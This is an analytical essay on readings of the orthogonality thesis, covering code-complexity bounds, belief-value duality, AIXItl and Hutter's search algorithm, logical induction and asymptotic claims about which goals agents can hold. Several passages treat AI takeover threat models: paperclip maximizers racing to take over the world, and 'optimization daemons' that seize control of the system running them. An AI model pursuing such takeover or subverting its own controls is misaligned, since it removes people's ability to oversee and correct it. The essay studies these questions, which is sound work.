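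Christiano also thinks that complex goals may take more resources to store and use. If an agent has 10^15 bits of storage and devotes 0.0000001% of it to its goal, the goal can take up a million bits. A component with room for only 10,000 bits can't hold that goal, so it has to act on something simpler. The agent could refer to its goal indirectly, as in "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there", but even that description might be longer than the simplest goals.

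This is a good reason to expect complex goals to require more resources than simple ones. But an agent paid to achieve a complex goal also has to store the details, as beliefs about what will earn the money. The strong form compares two agents pursuing the same U, so a requirement they share doesn't count against it.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky proposes a test that is looser than the inequality because it allows a small loss of efficiency. Orthogonality counts as true if a paperclip maximizer can be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about 100% as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap must vanish as agents become more sophisticated. He thinks 99% confidence in the thesis is too high even if a paperclip maximizer only has to be 50% as efficient, though he would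 call that version very likely. He also thinks human values are much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that makes an agent less efficient.

Christiano uses a toy model to show what a 5% disadvantage would mean. Two projects race to take over the world, and the more productive one wins. Productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two in either direction. A project that is 5% less productive on average then wins about 48% of the time instead of 50%. The disadvantage grows if there are more competitors, or if the random differences average out over a long race. So even if the strict inequality is false, paperclip maximizers might be nearly as dangerous as if it were true.

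### Counting the cost in bits

Taylor interprets the strong form in terms of code. On her reading, the code complexity of an agent is roughly that of its intelligence plus that of its goal, plus a constant. Writing K for description length, we can render this as

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + c.

This version measures the length of a program, while the inequality about paid agents measures what an agent needs to perform well. A short program that tries every option is extremely slow, while a chess program made longer by a large library of openings answers quickly. An agent might therefore score low on one measure and high on the other, so refuting one version needn't refute the other.

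The sign ≈ also combines two claims that we should keep apart:

- No surcharge: K(agent) ≤ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + c. The whole agent takes at most the sum of its parts.
- No discount: K(agent) ≥ K(intelligence) + K(goal) − c. The whole agent takes at least about as much as the sum.

Take a design that is 10,000 bits long and two goals that each take 2,000 bits to describe by themselves. Goal A has nothing in common with the design. Goal B uses concepts that the design already contains, so adding it takes only 300 further bits. Leaving out the small constant, the results are:

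| Goal | Length by itself | Further bits needed | Whole agent | No surcharge | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | True | True |
| B | 2,000 | 300 | 10,300 | True | False, by 1,700 bits |

Taylor argues that we should expect goals like B. If a mind works by building certain algebraic structures and looking for analogies between them and the world, it takes fewer extra bits to state a goal in terms of those structures. She concludes that the strong form is false, because some combinations of intelligence and goals are more natural than others.

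Her premise is very plausible, but it shows only that adding a goal to an agent can take fewer bits than the goal itself. Shared structure shortens the agent's program, so it can't make the addition take more bits than the goal. That would require something like a third goal of 2,000 bits that needs 2,500 further bits, because the program has to include a 500-bit patch that stops the agent from giving the goal up. Yudkowsky's claim that wanting a goal adds no difficulty rules out only these extra bits, so goal B doesn't refute it, though it does refute Taylor's approximate equality. If shorter programs are more common, the bits saved may matter a great deal for which agents are likely to arise, but that belongs to the statistical reading.

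If the design has a slot for its goal, it is fairly easy to show that giving it a goal adds no extra difficulty. We write the program for the design, then the program for the goal, then a short instruction that puts the goal in the slot. The instruction is the same for every goal, so its length is part of the constant c.

The harder problem is deciding what K(intelligence) refers to. Suppose the shortest program at the required level of intelligence takes 9,000 bits but has one goal built in and no slot for others, while the shortest design with a slot takes 10,000. If we take K(intelligence) to be 9,000 bits, an agent with goal A, which takes 2,000 bits, should take 11,000. If we have to use the design with the slot, the agent takes 12,000, which is 1,000 more. A defender of the claim can include those 1,000 bits in c, since they are the same for every goal that uses the slot, but the claim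 rules out less as c is allowed to grow.

### Arguments from ideal agents

Many arguments about orthogonality use an idealized rational agent. Its beliefs are probabilities, which it updates on evidence using Bayes' rule. Its preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The axioms don't determine which utility function, so defenders of orthogonality may see this model as support for their view.

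Taylor replies that the picture assumes extreme intelligence, because calculating exact probabilities and expected utilities is infeasible in any complex environment. This criticism is fair. Being able to choose any U in the formula for an ideal agent is good evidence for the existence reading, but it doesn't show how difficult different goals would be for an agent with limited resources.

She then uses the ideal to argue against the strong form. Agents with little intelligence tend to have beliefs and preferences far from the ideal, because they can't do the calculations. Highly intelligent agents tend to come close to it, because other agents could exploit them if they didn't. For example, suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. If it starts with tea, it pays to swap for juice, then for coffee, then for tea, so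 it ends up where it started but three cents poorer. A trader could keep repeating the cycle. So intelligence and preferences are not independent, which Taylor takes to refute the strong form and to cast doubt on the weak one.

The argument refutes the claim that any pattern of preferences can go with any level of intelligence. But consistency constrains the form of preferences and doesn't favour one goal over another. A paperclip maximizer and a stamp maximizer can both satisfy the axioms. The circular preferences in the example don't correspond to any utility function, so they were never in G. A weak agent that wants paperclips can't calculate exact expected utilities, but neither can a weak agent that makes paperclips for pay. Both have to approximate, and the argument doesn't imply that the one that wants paperclips will do it worse.

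A commenter on Yudkowsky's page warns that if defenders of the thesis may exclude circular preferences, greater understanding might rule out other goals too. The thesis is a tautology if "goals" means whatever goals powerful agents can have. Yudkowsky answers that the arguments that depend on orthogonality still work if we consider only agents without circular preferences, since both a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer would still be possible. His answer is adequate as long as defenders fix the restriction in advance, rather than removing paperclips from G if they discover that powerful agents can't want them.

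### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor's other argument relies on what she calls the duality of beliefs and values, an idea she credits to Abram Demski. An agent's choices depend on its probabilities multiplied by its utilities. If we double the weight it gives to certain possibilities and halve the utilities of what happens in them, it will make the same choices. We therefore can't determine from its behaviour which combination of beliefs and values it has.

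In her notation, P(w) is the agent's probability for world w, r(a, w) is the outcome of action a in that world, and the agent picks the action that maximizes Σ P(w) · U(r(a, w)). Let e be a fact that is true in some worlds. The second agent's probabilities P′ are proportional to 2P(w) where e is true and to P(w) where it is false. Its utilities U′ are half of U where e is true and equal to U where it is false. The two factors cancel, so both agents rank all actions identically.

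Suppose an agent that counts paperclips is choosing a site for a factory, and e is the fact that there will be a flood. The agent assigns a flood a probability of 1/2. A factory on the hill will make 60 paperclips either way. A factory in the valley will make 100 if there is no flood and none if there is. The agent expects 60 from the hill and 50 from the valley, so it builds on the hill.

The second agent starts with the same probabilities and doubles the weight of a flood. The weights are now 2 to 1, so its probability of a flood is 2/3. It also values paperclips half as much if there is a flood.

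| Agent | Probability of a flood | Value of the hill | Value of the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/2 × 60 + 1/2 × 60 = 60 | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 100 = 50 |
| Second | 2/3 | 2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 60 = 40 | 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 100 ≈ 33.3 |

The second agent's values are all two-thirds of the first agent's, and it also builds on the hill.

This calculation works only if an outcome records whether there was a flood. The hill yields 60 paperclips in both worlds, but the second agent values them at 30 if there is a flood and at 60 if there isn't. If an outcome were just a number of paperclips, U′ would have to give "60 paperclips" two different values, which no function can do.

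No other choice of U′ would solve the problem. Suppose both agents must choose between two options. One gives 60 paperclips if there is a flood and none otherwise, and the other gives 60 if there is no flood and none otherwise. The first agent is indifferent, because it expects 30 either way. The second agent thinks a flood is twice as likely as no flood. If it cares only about the number of paperclips, it can be indifferent only if 60 paperclips are worth the same to it as none. So if an agent's goal depends only on the number of paperclips, we can sometimes separate its beliefs from its values by observing its choices. The duality is exact only if the goal may also depend on the fact whose probability changed.

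Taylor then argues that beliefs probably cannot be combined freely with every level of intelligence, and that since values are interchangeable with beliefs, values probably cannot be either. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from ideal agents. She also mentions the reply that some part of an agent's beliefs might vary as freely as its values while the rest changes with intelligence, but she doubts that beliefs and values divide so neatly.

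Even where the duality holds, it doesn't show that unusual values make an agent perform worse. It changes beliefs and values together in a way that leaves every choice unchanged, so the second agent makes exactly as many paperclips as the first despite its strange view of floods. Strange beliefs usually harm an agent because nothing compensates for them. If we had given the second agent its inflated fear of floods without changing its values, it would have passed up good sites in the valley. That loss would have come from mistaken beliefs, and the duality gives us no reason to attribute it to unusual values.

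Taylor has a sharper objection to the argument from payment. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine believing that paperclips are extremely valuable to us because he expects us to find it hard to imagine wanting them for themselves. He has replaced a strange value with a strange belief, as the duality allows. But an intelligent agent will revise its beliefs about what the aliens will reward as it learns more, so Taylor thinks it should revise its values too.

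The first half of this is right, and it makes clear what the argument from payment assumes. A desire for paperclips acts like a belief in payment only as long as the belief stays fixed. If the paid agent discovers that the aliens were lying, it will stop, while the agent that wants paperclips will carry on. But this doesn't make wanting paperclips any harder than making them for payment. For the strong form, we can stipulate that the aliens are honest and that the agent knows it, so that we are comparing two agents with equally fixed reasons to make paperclips. Whether real agents revise their desires as they revise their beliefs is a question about goal preservation.

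### When others can see what an agent wants

In the cases so far, other agents could not tell why an agent makes paperclips. The mathematician Adrien Sicart claims to refute the strong form with games in which an agent with a final goal does worse than an equivalent agent that pursues the same thing for another reason. In the discussion of his post *Orthogonality thesis proof that strong form does not hold*, the agent with the fixed goal is called Clip-maniac, and the one that does better is called Clippy.

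Such a game is easy to construct. Suppose a gatekeeper can read minds and owns all the wire. It gives enough wire for 500,000 paperclips to any agent that asks, unless the agent wants paperclips for their own sake. An agent that makes paperclips for pay will then make 500,000, while one that wants them for their own sake will make none, however cleverly it plans.

One commenter replied that Clip-maniac should rewrite itself as Clippy. In the gatekeeper's game, it could make itself want money instead, collect the wire and make the paperclips for pay. This nearly rescues the strong form. But rewriting itself is extra work that the paid agent doesn't have to do, so the strict inequality fails by that amount. The agent also no longer wants paperclips by the time it makes them. Sicart answered that his result would at least refute a "Stronger Strong Form" about agents that can't change their final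 goals, which is correct if the gatekeeper is part of the environment.

Another reply was that Sicart had chosen a crippled version of the agent that could not follow the winning strategy. Sicart said this was exactly what he needed to prove. He is right if the agent's goal prevents it from following that strategy. If the agent fails only because its designer left out an ability that another paperclip maximizer could have, Sicart has chosen a bad design, and the strong form requires only that a good one exist.

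The most useful reply was that the strong form holds in environments that respond only to what an agent does. Once an agent is a physical object that others can inspect, one can construct counterexamples in which the environment punishes the agent for whatever it happens to be. The gatekeeper example contradicts only one of Yudkowsky's formulations. He says that wanting U adds no difficulty to the agent's internal cognition, and this still holds, because the agent that wants paperclips knows just as well how to make them and lacks only the wire. But he also says that an agent that wants U can be at least as good at achieving it as someone working for pay, which is false in this environment.

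Miller and colleagues explain why an agent can't always get around such a problem by keeping its goal and behaving as if it had changed it. Sometimes the behaviour that leads to better results by the standard of U is changing U itself. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts a different utility function. They say an agent will typically have a reason to change its goal only if it cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent that is by far the most powerful one around doesn't need to worry about how others treat it.

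Sicart goes further and says that the strong form probably never holds in any environment that matters for AI alignment. His counterexample doesn't support this, because one game doesn't show that most environments are like it. We could just as easily imagine an environment where wanting paperclips is an advantage, because a gatekeeper distrusts hired workers and gives wire only to agents that sincerely love paperclips.

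## Asymptotic readings: what holds as intelligence and resources grow

Some disagreements about orthogonality concern only what happens as intelligence and resources grow. A critic may accept that a paperclip maximizer is possible at human-level intelligence but predict that such agents become impossible, or extremely inefficient, far above it. A defender may grant that odd goals need extra computing power and still expect the extra to become negligible.

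### Which goals remain possible

Let S(n) be the set of goals that an agent at exactly level n can have:

S(n) = {U ∈ G : some π in A is at level n and has goal U}.

This notation and the formulas below are renderings of claims the writers made in words. The word "exactly" is necessary because if an agent at level 9 also counted as being at level 5, every goal possible at level 9 would automatically be possible at level 5. We could not then express Bostrom's caveat that a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a complex goal.

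| Name | Claim | Rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | Every goal is possible at every level | ∀n: S(n) = G |
| Eventual range | Every goal is possible from some level on | ∀U ∃N ∀n ≥ N: U ∈ S(n) |
| Permanent loss | Some goal is impossible from some level on | ∃U ∃N ∀n ≥ N: U ∉ S(n) |
| Diagonality | The possible goals close in on a single goal U* | ∃U* ∀ε > 0 ∃N ∀n ≥ N: every goal in S(n) is within ε of U* |

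Diagonality requires a measure of distance between goals, such as the share of pairs of outcomes that two goals rank differently. It also requires S(n) to be nonempty, because otherwise it would be vacuously true at levels that no agent can reach.

Bostrom's caveat fits the eventual range. If each level adds room for 1,000 bits of goal, a 1,500-bit goal is impossible at level 1 but possible from level 2 on, and a million-bit goal is possible only from level 1,000. Every goal is possible at some level, but if goals can be arbitrarily long, no level allows all of them. Taylor gives the similar example of an animal that can't do mathematics and so won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. Armstrong remarks that one can always make an agent stupider. Without exceptions like these, his remark would make the eventual range entail the full range, because any goal possible at a high level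 would be possible at every lower one.

The full range entails the eventual range, which contradicts permanent loss. If G contains two goals that are some distance apart, diagonality implies that at least one of them must eventually be too far from U*. It then entails permanent loss, and so contradicts both the full range and the eventual range. Permanent loss doesn't entail diagonality, because agents could lose the ability to want paperclips but still be able to want stamps or poems.

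The eventual range and permanent loss can also both be false. In an artificial example, a goal might be possible at even levels and impossible at odd ones, so it is never permanently lost, but there is also no level beyond which it is always possible. This example helps distinguish the eventual range from Yudkowsky's weak form, that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". Read literally, the weak form means that for every goal and every level, the goal is possible at some higher level, which is exactly the denial of permanent loss. Finding a goal that is impossible at one level would refute the full range but not Yudkowsky's claim. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft proposed defending an "Upscalability thesis" instead, which says that if an agent with some goal is possible, so is a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal. Applied repeatedly,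 this rules out the permanent loss of any goal that was ever possible, but it doesn't cover goals that never were.

The answer also depends on the class A. If A contains every logically possible agent, diagonality is false, because the world-model formula from the existence reading already gives capable agents for any goal about outcomes. The question remains open only if A is limited to agents with limited resources or agents that people could build, or if diagonality is a claim about which goals agents usually have. Taylor took the image of a diagonal from the philosopher Nick Land, found no exact statement of it in his work and wrote her own, in which final goals "tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases". The words "tend to" suit the claim about usual goals. On that interpretation, diagonality is compatible with the full range of goals, since every goal could remain possible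 while nearly all agents had goals close to a single one.

All of this assumes a fixed scale of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's score can't exceed 1, so on their scale unlimited growth has to mean getting ever closer to the maximum. Levels 1, 2 and 3 could stand for 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the maximum, for example. Relabeling the levels this way doesn't change any of the claims about the long run, but changing how agents rank against each other can. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some choice of weights brings that policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. With weights that favor doing nothing, an idle agent would rank among the most intelligent, and S(n) at the highest levels would include any goals we were willing to ascribe to it.

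### Where obliqueness belongs

Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that diagonality and Yudkowsky's strong form are both false, and that agents don't tend to divide neatly into a value-like part that is independent of intelligence and a belief-like part that converges as intelligence grows. In her summary, more intelligence tends to change values without making them all the same.

Only the denial of diagonality constrains S(n). The strong form is about how hard it is to combine intelligence with a given goal, and the claim about dividing agents into parts is about their internal structure. Obliqueness is therefore compatible with the full range, the eventual range and permanent loss. Taylor leaves the matter open. She says the weak form of orthogonality may fail if some values don't fit a realistic picture of the world, which would be permanent loss. But her rough argument against diagonality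 is that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible and coherent.

Taylor also guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees away from being diagonal, and one commenter suspects an angle more like 60. Taylor admits it's unclear what question her number is meant to answer. The angle can't be derived from S(n), which covers only whether a goal is possible. It would need some measure of how far a typical agent's goal moves with each gain in intelligence, and neither Taylor nor the commenter proposes one.

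### Costs that fade and costs that don't

S(n) doesn't account for the resources an agent needs. Let T be the least that any agent working for pay needs to reach a given score. Under the no-extra-cost reading, some agent that wants the same thing for its own sake must be able to reach that score with no more than T. An asymptotic version allows it more, as long as the extra doesn't grow too fast as T grows.

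With an additive constant, the agent never needs more than T + c. With a vanishing fraction, the extra may grow forever but shrinks as a share of T. For example, an agent that needs T + T^0.9 uses 10% extra when T is 10^10 and 1% extra when T is 10^20, although the extra has risen from 10^9 to 10^18. With a constant factor, such as 1.05T, the extra stays at 5% of T. An agent that needs T log T eventually exceeds any constant multiple of T.

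The ratios to T look like this, with logarithms to base 10:

| T | T + 10^12 | 1.05T | T log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 1,001 | 1.05 | 9 |
| 10^15 | 1.001 | 1.05 | 15 |
| 10^21 | 1.000000001 | 1.05 | 21 |

Using base-2 logarithms would multiply the last column by about 3.3. The additive constant gives by far the largest overhead in the top row and by far the smallest in the bottom row. It equals the T log T overhead at T = 10^11, where both agents need 11 times as much as the paid one, and the 5% overhead at T = 2 × 10^13.

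Suppose the most efficient agent with any other goal needs T units of resources for a task. Under Yudkowsky's test, a paperclip maximizer should be about 95% as efficient as any other agent, so it may need up to about 1.05T. Christiano's standard is stricter because it requires the relative gap to vanish as T grows. A constant factor of 1.05 fails that standard, but a fixed overhead of 10^12 units passes because it becomes negligible relative to T. A paperclip maximizer that needs T log T units fails both, since its relative overhead keeps growing with T.

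It also matters whether one bound covers all goals. Suppose that pursuing the k-th goal on an endless list takes T + 10^k units of resources. For each goal, the ratio of this total to T approaches 1 as T grows. But when T is 10^15, goal 12 takes 0.1% more than T, goal 15 takes twice T, and goal 18 takes 1,001 times T. At any larger T, some goals further down the list still have overheads just as large relative to T. The ratios therefore converge pointwise (for each goal separately) but not uniformly (for all goals at once).

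*Orthogonality is expensive* observes that machine learning often favours agents that learn a policy directly from reward over agents with a separate world model, goal and planner. The directly trained agents are less general, and may do very badly if the reward changes, but they do most of their computation in advance, during training. As an invented example, suppose a planner uses 1,000 units of computation per decision, while a trained policy uses 10^9 units in training and 1 unit per decision. After about a million decisions the trained policy has used less computation in total, and in the long run the planner uses nearly 1,000 times as much. As before, the extra computation comes from keeping the goal replaceable, whatever the goal is.

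### AIXItl and its running time

Two constructions by Marcus Hutter come with explicit bounds of this sort. AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI, takes three limits from its user: a maximum length l for programs, a maximum time t per decision, and a length P for proofs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* sets out how it works:

1. Write out every string of P bits and keep those that prove, for some program, that it never predicts more reward than its policy can be expected to bring.
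2. Discard any of those programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each round, run all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each proposes an action and predicts a reward.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest prediction, observe the result and go back to step 3.

AIXItl requires a proof that each program doesn't overestimate its reward, because otherwise a program that always predicted the maximum reward would be chosen every round. AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its limits on program length (l), computation time per decision (t) and proof length (P), as measured by how high a reward prediction can be justified by proof. Each decision takes on the order of 2^l · t steps, after a setup on the order of P² · 2^P steps.

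If l and P are fixed, the overhead is therefore a constant factor plus an additive constant, and both are the same whether the rewards are for paperclips or for stamps. A defender of orthogonality would want this kind of uniform bound. But the goal is given as a reward, as it is for AIXI and for the agents in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018). Presumably, the fix is the same as for AIXI, which is to replace the reward with U. U would have to be computable and bounded, and the proofs in step 1 would have to be about U.

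The factor 2^l is constant only for a fixed program length l, and it doubles with each extra bit. AIXItl can therefore match better agents using a fixed multiple of their computation if they have more hardware but programs of the same length, but that multiple grows exponentially if they are more sophisticated and need longer programs. Even when programs are limited to 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text) and a million steps each, AIXItl takes around 10^36 steps to make a decision. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years.

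AIXItl is also not guaranteed to match a program that makes good decisions if no one can prove a useful lower bound on the reward they bring. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges this, but expresses doubt that good decisions can ever be completely separated from their justification. Trained neural networks look like a serious counterexample, since they often perform well without any proof that they will.

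### The fastest and shortest algorithm

Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) removed the enormous factor multiplying the main running time. His algorithm, M, starts from an exact specification of a function, which here could be "given this situation, output the action that leads to the most paperclips according to this model".

M does three things in parallel. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show both that some program p computes the specified function and that p takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x. It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the input it has been given. With the remaining 80% it runs whichever program has the lowest limit so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one finishes. The published bound is

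time_M(x) ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_{t_p}(x) + c_p.

The bound holds for every program p that M could find in this way, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The term time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to compute the time limit, which is usually short. The constants d_p and c_p don't depend on the input. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) calls a problem "well-defined" if its solutions can be proved correct and have provable time limits that are quick to compute.

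The specification can contain any computable goal, and the factor is 5 for all of them. So, for problems of this type with large enough inputs, an agent that chooses actions by U needs at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably makes the same choices for pay. This asymptotic bound, with its constant factor, doesn't establish the strong form or meet Christiano's standard. Hutter could bring the 5 down towards 4, but no further, and doing so would make the constants larger.

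The additive constant varies more between goals. It is roughly 80 · 2^L · L², up to a further constant, where L is the length in bits of the proof about p. For a 1,000-bit proof, that is more than 10^300 steps. Hutter remarks that he left out how his constants depend on the specification because he was treating it as fixed, but the specification changes when we compare goals. A goal whose best program has a proof 10 bits longer gets an additive constant about 1,000 times as large. The bound on the additive term is therefore pointwise, with a different constant for each goal and no maximum. An agent that faces the same problem repeatedly can at least store the results of its proof search, so it takes these c_p steps only once.

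The requirement of exact proof also excludes a great deal. If a program has no good time limit that is quick to compute, the factor of 5 in M's time bound becomes d_p + 5, which is huge. Hutter says the theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because every program for them can be improved upon by another. M avoids this difficulty by excluding programs without proofs.

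The word "shortest" in the title bears on the difference between counting an agent's code and counting its running time. Hutter proves that a single program can be nearly as short as any that provably computes the function and, apart from the additive terms, run within a factor of 5 of the fastest. A longer program can save at most a finite number of steps, though that number may be huge, such as 10^300. The chess program with a large library of openings therefore loses its advantage in the limit.

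An asymptotically faster method can be of little use in practice, as matrix multiplication shows. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. Another method takes c · n^2.81 steps, which is fewer once n is large enough, but Hutter wrote that c was so large that nobody used the method at the sizes that occurred in practice. He ended his paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are fast or slow at practical sizes. His examples suggested slow ones, though he allowed that this might only reflect our inability to do better.

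These constants are upper bounds for particular designs, so they don't establish whether a realistic agent would need a lot of extra computation or very little. A bound of 10^300 extra steps shows only that the number of extra steps is finite. An efficient paperclip maximizer might need far fewer, or none. A critic can also accept Hutter's theorem and consistently claim that wanting paperclips doubles the computation needed for every decision on every computer we could build.

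### Beliefs that reasoning changes but doesn't settle

Taylor thinks that a model of limited reasoning is a better guide here than ideal agents, and she uses the one in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Every day a theorem prover produces more theorems, and a growing number of simple programs trade at the current prices. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

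This condition implies that each price must eventually settle. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and gain 20 cents every time. The price of a provable statement goes to 1, and that of a refutable one to 0. The price of an undecidable statement, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, settles strictly between 0 and 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this is desirable because a reasoner can later adopt such a statement as an assumption and update smoothly, whereas adopting a statement whose probability is already 0 causes problems.

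For undecidable statements, then, no amount of reasoning forces the answer, and Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality. Every price in a given market converges, but one market may settle at 30% for an undecidable statement and another at 70%, with neither open to exploitation. Reasoners can therefore each settle on a probability without agreeing, whereas diagonality requires them to agree.

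The prices also respond to reasoning. Suppose a market prices undecidable statement A at 70 cents and undecidable statement B at 50, and A then turns out to imply B. A can't be more probable than B, so the prices have to move, perhaps to 58 and 62 cents, although nobody will ever prove or refute either statement. Garrabrant and colleagues give a larger example in which exactly three statements in each group of seven are true. The prices in each group come to add up to about 3, while news about related statements moves the individual prices up and down.

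Taylor extends her argument from beliefs to values by imagining that symbols for utility are added to the market's language. Judgments about how good outcomes are would then have prices too, and those prices would shift towards consistency with one another as reasoning went on. Because it is hard to tell in advance which statements are undecidable, she sees no clean way to separate a part of the reasoner that converges from a part that never changes. She defends a duality between beliefs and values, under which even undecidable beliefs partly play the role of a final goal.

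How widely Taylor's argument applies depends on how completely the goal is specified. If U is a program that counts paperclips in a finished model of the world, then "this outcome has a utility of 12" is provable or refutable, and its probability goes to 1 or 0. More reasoning improves the agent's estimate of U without changing U. The drift that Taylor describes requires axioms that leave U partly undefined. This may describe people well, since they often find out what they value by thinking about it, but it doesn't show that an agent with a fully specified goal is impossible or needs extra resources. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, so the step from probabilities to goals is Taylor's own.

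One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's condition about tractable goals already covers undecidability. Suppose two agents have the same U, which is to make paperclips if some undecidable statement is true and stamps if it is false. An agent that settles on a 70% probability that the statement is true will make paperclips, and one that settles on 30% will make stamps. But agents paid on the same terms would differ in the same way, so the difficulty comes from the goal, not from wanting it. This seems to be a correct defence of the strong form. The example also shows that agents with the same final goals, even if intelligence led them to those goals, could still disagree about what to do.

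### The cost of suppressing subprocesses

The rogue internal processes that Christiano mentions could arise when an agent searches through many plans, hypotheses or programs. The search may find a program that is itself an agent with a different goal, and that program may gain control of the system running it. Taylor calls such programs "optimization daemons". One of her examples is a trader in a logical inductor that manipulates prices to bring about a copy of itself in the real world. In an earlier post she argued that maximally efficient agents will have such subprocesses and will have to devote some resources to an "immune system" against them.

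She argues by analogy with human society that the cost might grow. If the world spent 10% more on protecting itself from nations, each nation 10% more on protecting itself from its cities, each city 10% more on protecting itself from its residents, and so on down to the parts of cells, total spending would rise by far more than 10%. To estimate the increase for an agent, suppose that each of its processes supervises ten others, so that 10^9 processes at the bottom require 9 levels of supervision. She gives no formula, and the increase could be calculated in at least two ways.

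| Processes at the bottom | Levels | Each level adds 10% of the basic cost | Each level multiplies the total by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10^15 | 15 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 10^21 | 21 | 3.1 | 7.4 |

The third column grows with the logarithm of the number of processes, and the last column grows faster. Both eventually exceed any constant factor, though neither is alarming at these sizes. Taylor says she isn't sure how realistic the picture is.

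Even a growing burden does not weaken orthogonality if every agent has to bear it. Taylor gives the example of cancer, which can kill a whale, but any animal that lived as whales do would need the same defences, so cancer is no special disadvantage of having a whale's values. Similarly, a subprocess that took over an agent would need its own defences against being taken over, so the paid agent and the agent that wants paperclips would bear the same burden. She notes one exception, in which no agent bothers to defend itself and it is "daemons all the way down".

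In a comment on that post, cited in Taylor's 2024 essay on obliqueness, Christiano finds this exception relatively plausible. A sophisticated agent of this kind loses value when its own subprocesses take over, but on average it gains just as much by taking over others, so it accepts the risk. Agents that cheat by defending themselves lose out if the internal competition is fierce enough, because defence uses resources. Christiano concludes that the orthogonality thesis is probably false if defence also carries an overhead that grows with the logarithm of an agent's complexity, and he calls this the most likely way for the thesis to fail. Agents would end up serving a "grand bargain" among whatever values efficient subprocesses tend to have.

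How this would affect S(n) depends on what a level measures. If it measures results, a paperclip maximizer with a logarithmic overhead can reach any level by using more computing power, so paperclips stay in S(n). If it measures results relative to the best any agent could achieve with the same resources, the maximizer falls further behind as intelligence and resources grow, and paperclips permanently drop out of S(n) at the highest levels. Christiano's conclusion requires the relative measure or some limit on resources.

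How hard a goal is to sustain may also depend on the goal. Taylor considers an agent that runs on a real computer but cares only about events in a purely mathematical one. It would guard against subprocesses that exploit errors in its calculations, but it would have no reason to guard against those that exploit flaws in the physical memory chips, because the chips aren't part of the world it cares about. Such goals might be much harder to sustain at high levels of intelligence than the goal of making paperclips.

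All of this is speculation about agents nobody has built. A commenter replied to Christiano that a well-constructed mind may not develop sophisticated subprocesses of this kind, and that the brain's visual system, for example, never seems to try to take over. Christiano thinks even a logarithmic overhead is unlikely to be large enough to matter today. He sees it mainly as an obstacle to proving that an agent with a chosen goal can be asymptotically efficient.

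### Finite evidence about a limit

Experiments on agents up to some level N can't refute the eventual range, permanent loss or diagonality, because each depends only on what happens at arbitrarily high levels. S(n) could equal G for the first million levels and then shrink to a single goal, or contain a single goal for the first million and then expand to include them all. The full range is easier to refute, since one goal that is impossible at one level is enough, but failing to build an agent with that goal doesn't prove that the agent is impossible.

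Logical induction shows that a reasoner can have good properties in the limit despite behaving badly at finite times. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could wreck a market's prices for a day without affecting its properties in the limit. A reasoner could give each of two incompatible statements a probability of 100% until the day it worked out which was true, and still count as coherent in the limit.

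Measurements of overhead are more informative when we have particular curves to compare. At T = 2 × 10^13, an agent that needs T + 10^12 and one that needs 1.05T both have an overhead of 5%, so a measurement there can't distinguish them. At ten times that size, the overheads are 0.5% and 5%. A measurement there would rule out one of the two curves, but it couldn't exclude a curve that follows T + 10^12 up to 10^30 and T log T from there on. We may reasonably think such a curve unlikely because it is so contrived, but that judgment depends on a prior view about which curves are plausible. Someone who expects a change of regime, perhaps because subprocesses become dangerous only in very large agents, won't share that view.

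For people deciding what to build, the range of computer sizes they can reach matters more than the limit. If wanting paperclips adds a 5% overhead on every computer anyone will own this century, it makes no difference to them whether that overhead vanishes or grows without bound at sizes beyond 10^300. A theorem about the limit helps them only if its constants are small enough for the bound to apply within the range they can reach, and the constants in Hutter's theorem are too large.

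## The goal-preservation reading: whether a goal survives gains in intelligence

The set S(n) contains the goals that agents at intelligence level n can have, but it doesn't describe how an agent gets from one level to the next. Paperclip maximizers might be possible at both level 5 and level 10 even if making the level-5 agent more intelligent would always change its goal. Armstrong leaves open whether the level-5 maximizer could become the level-10 one.

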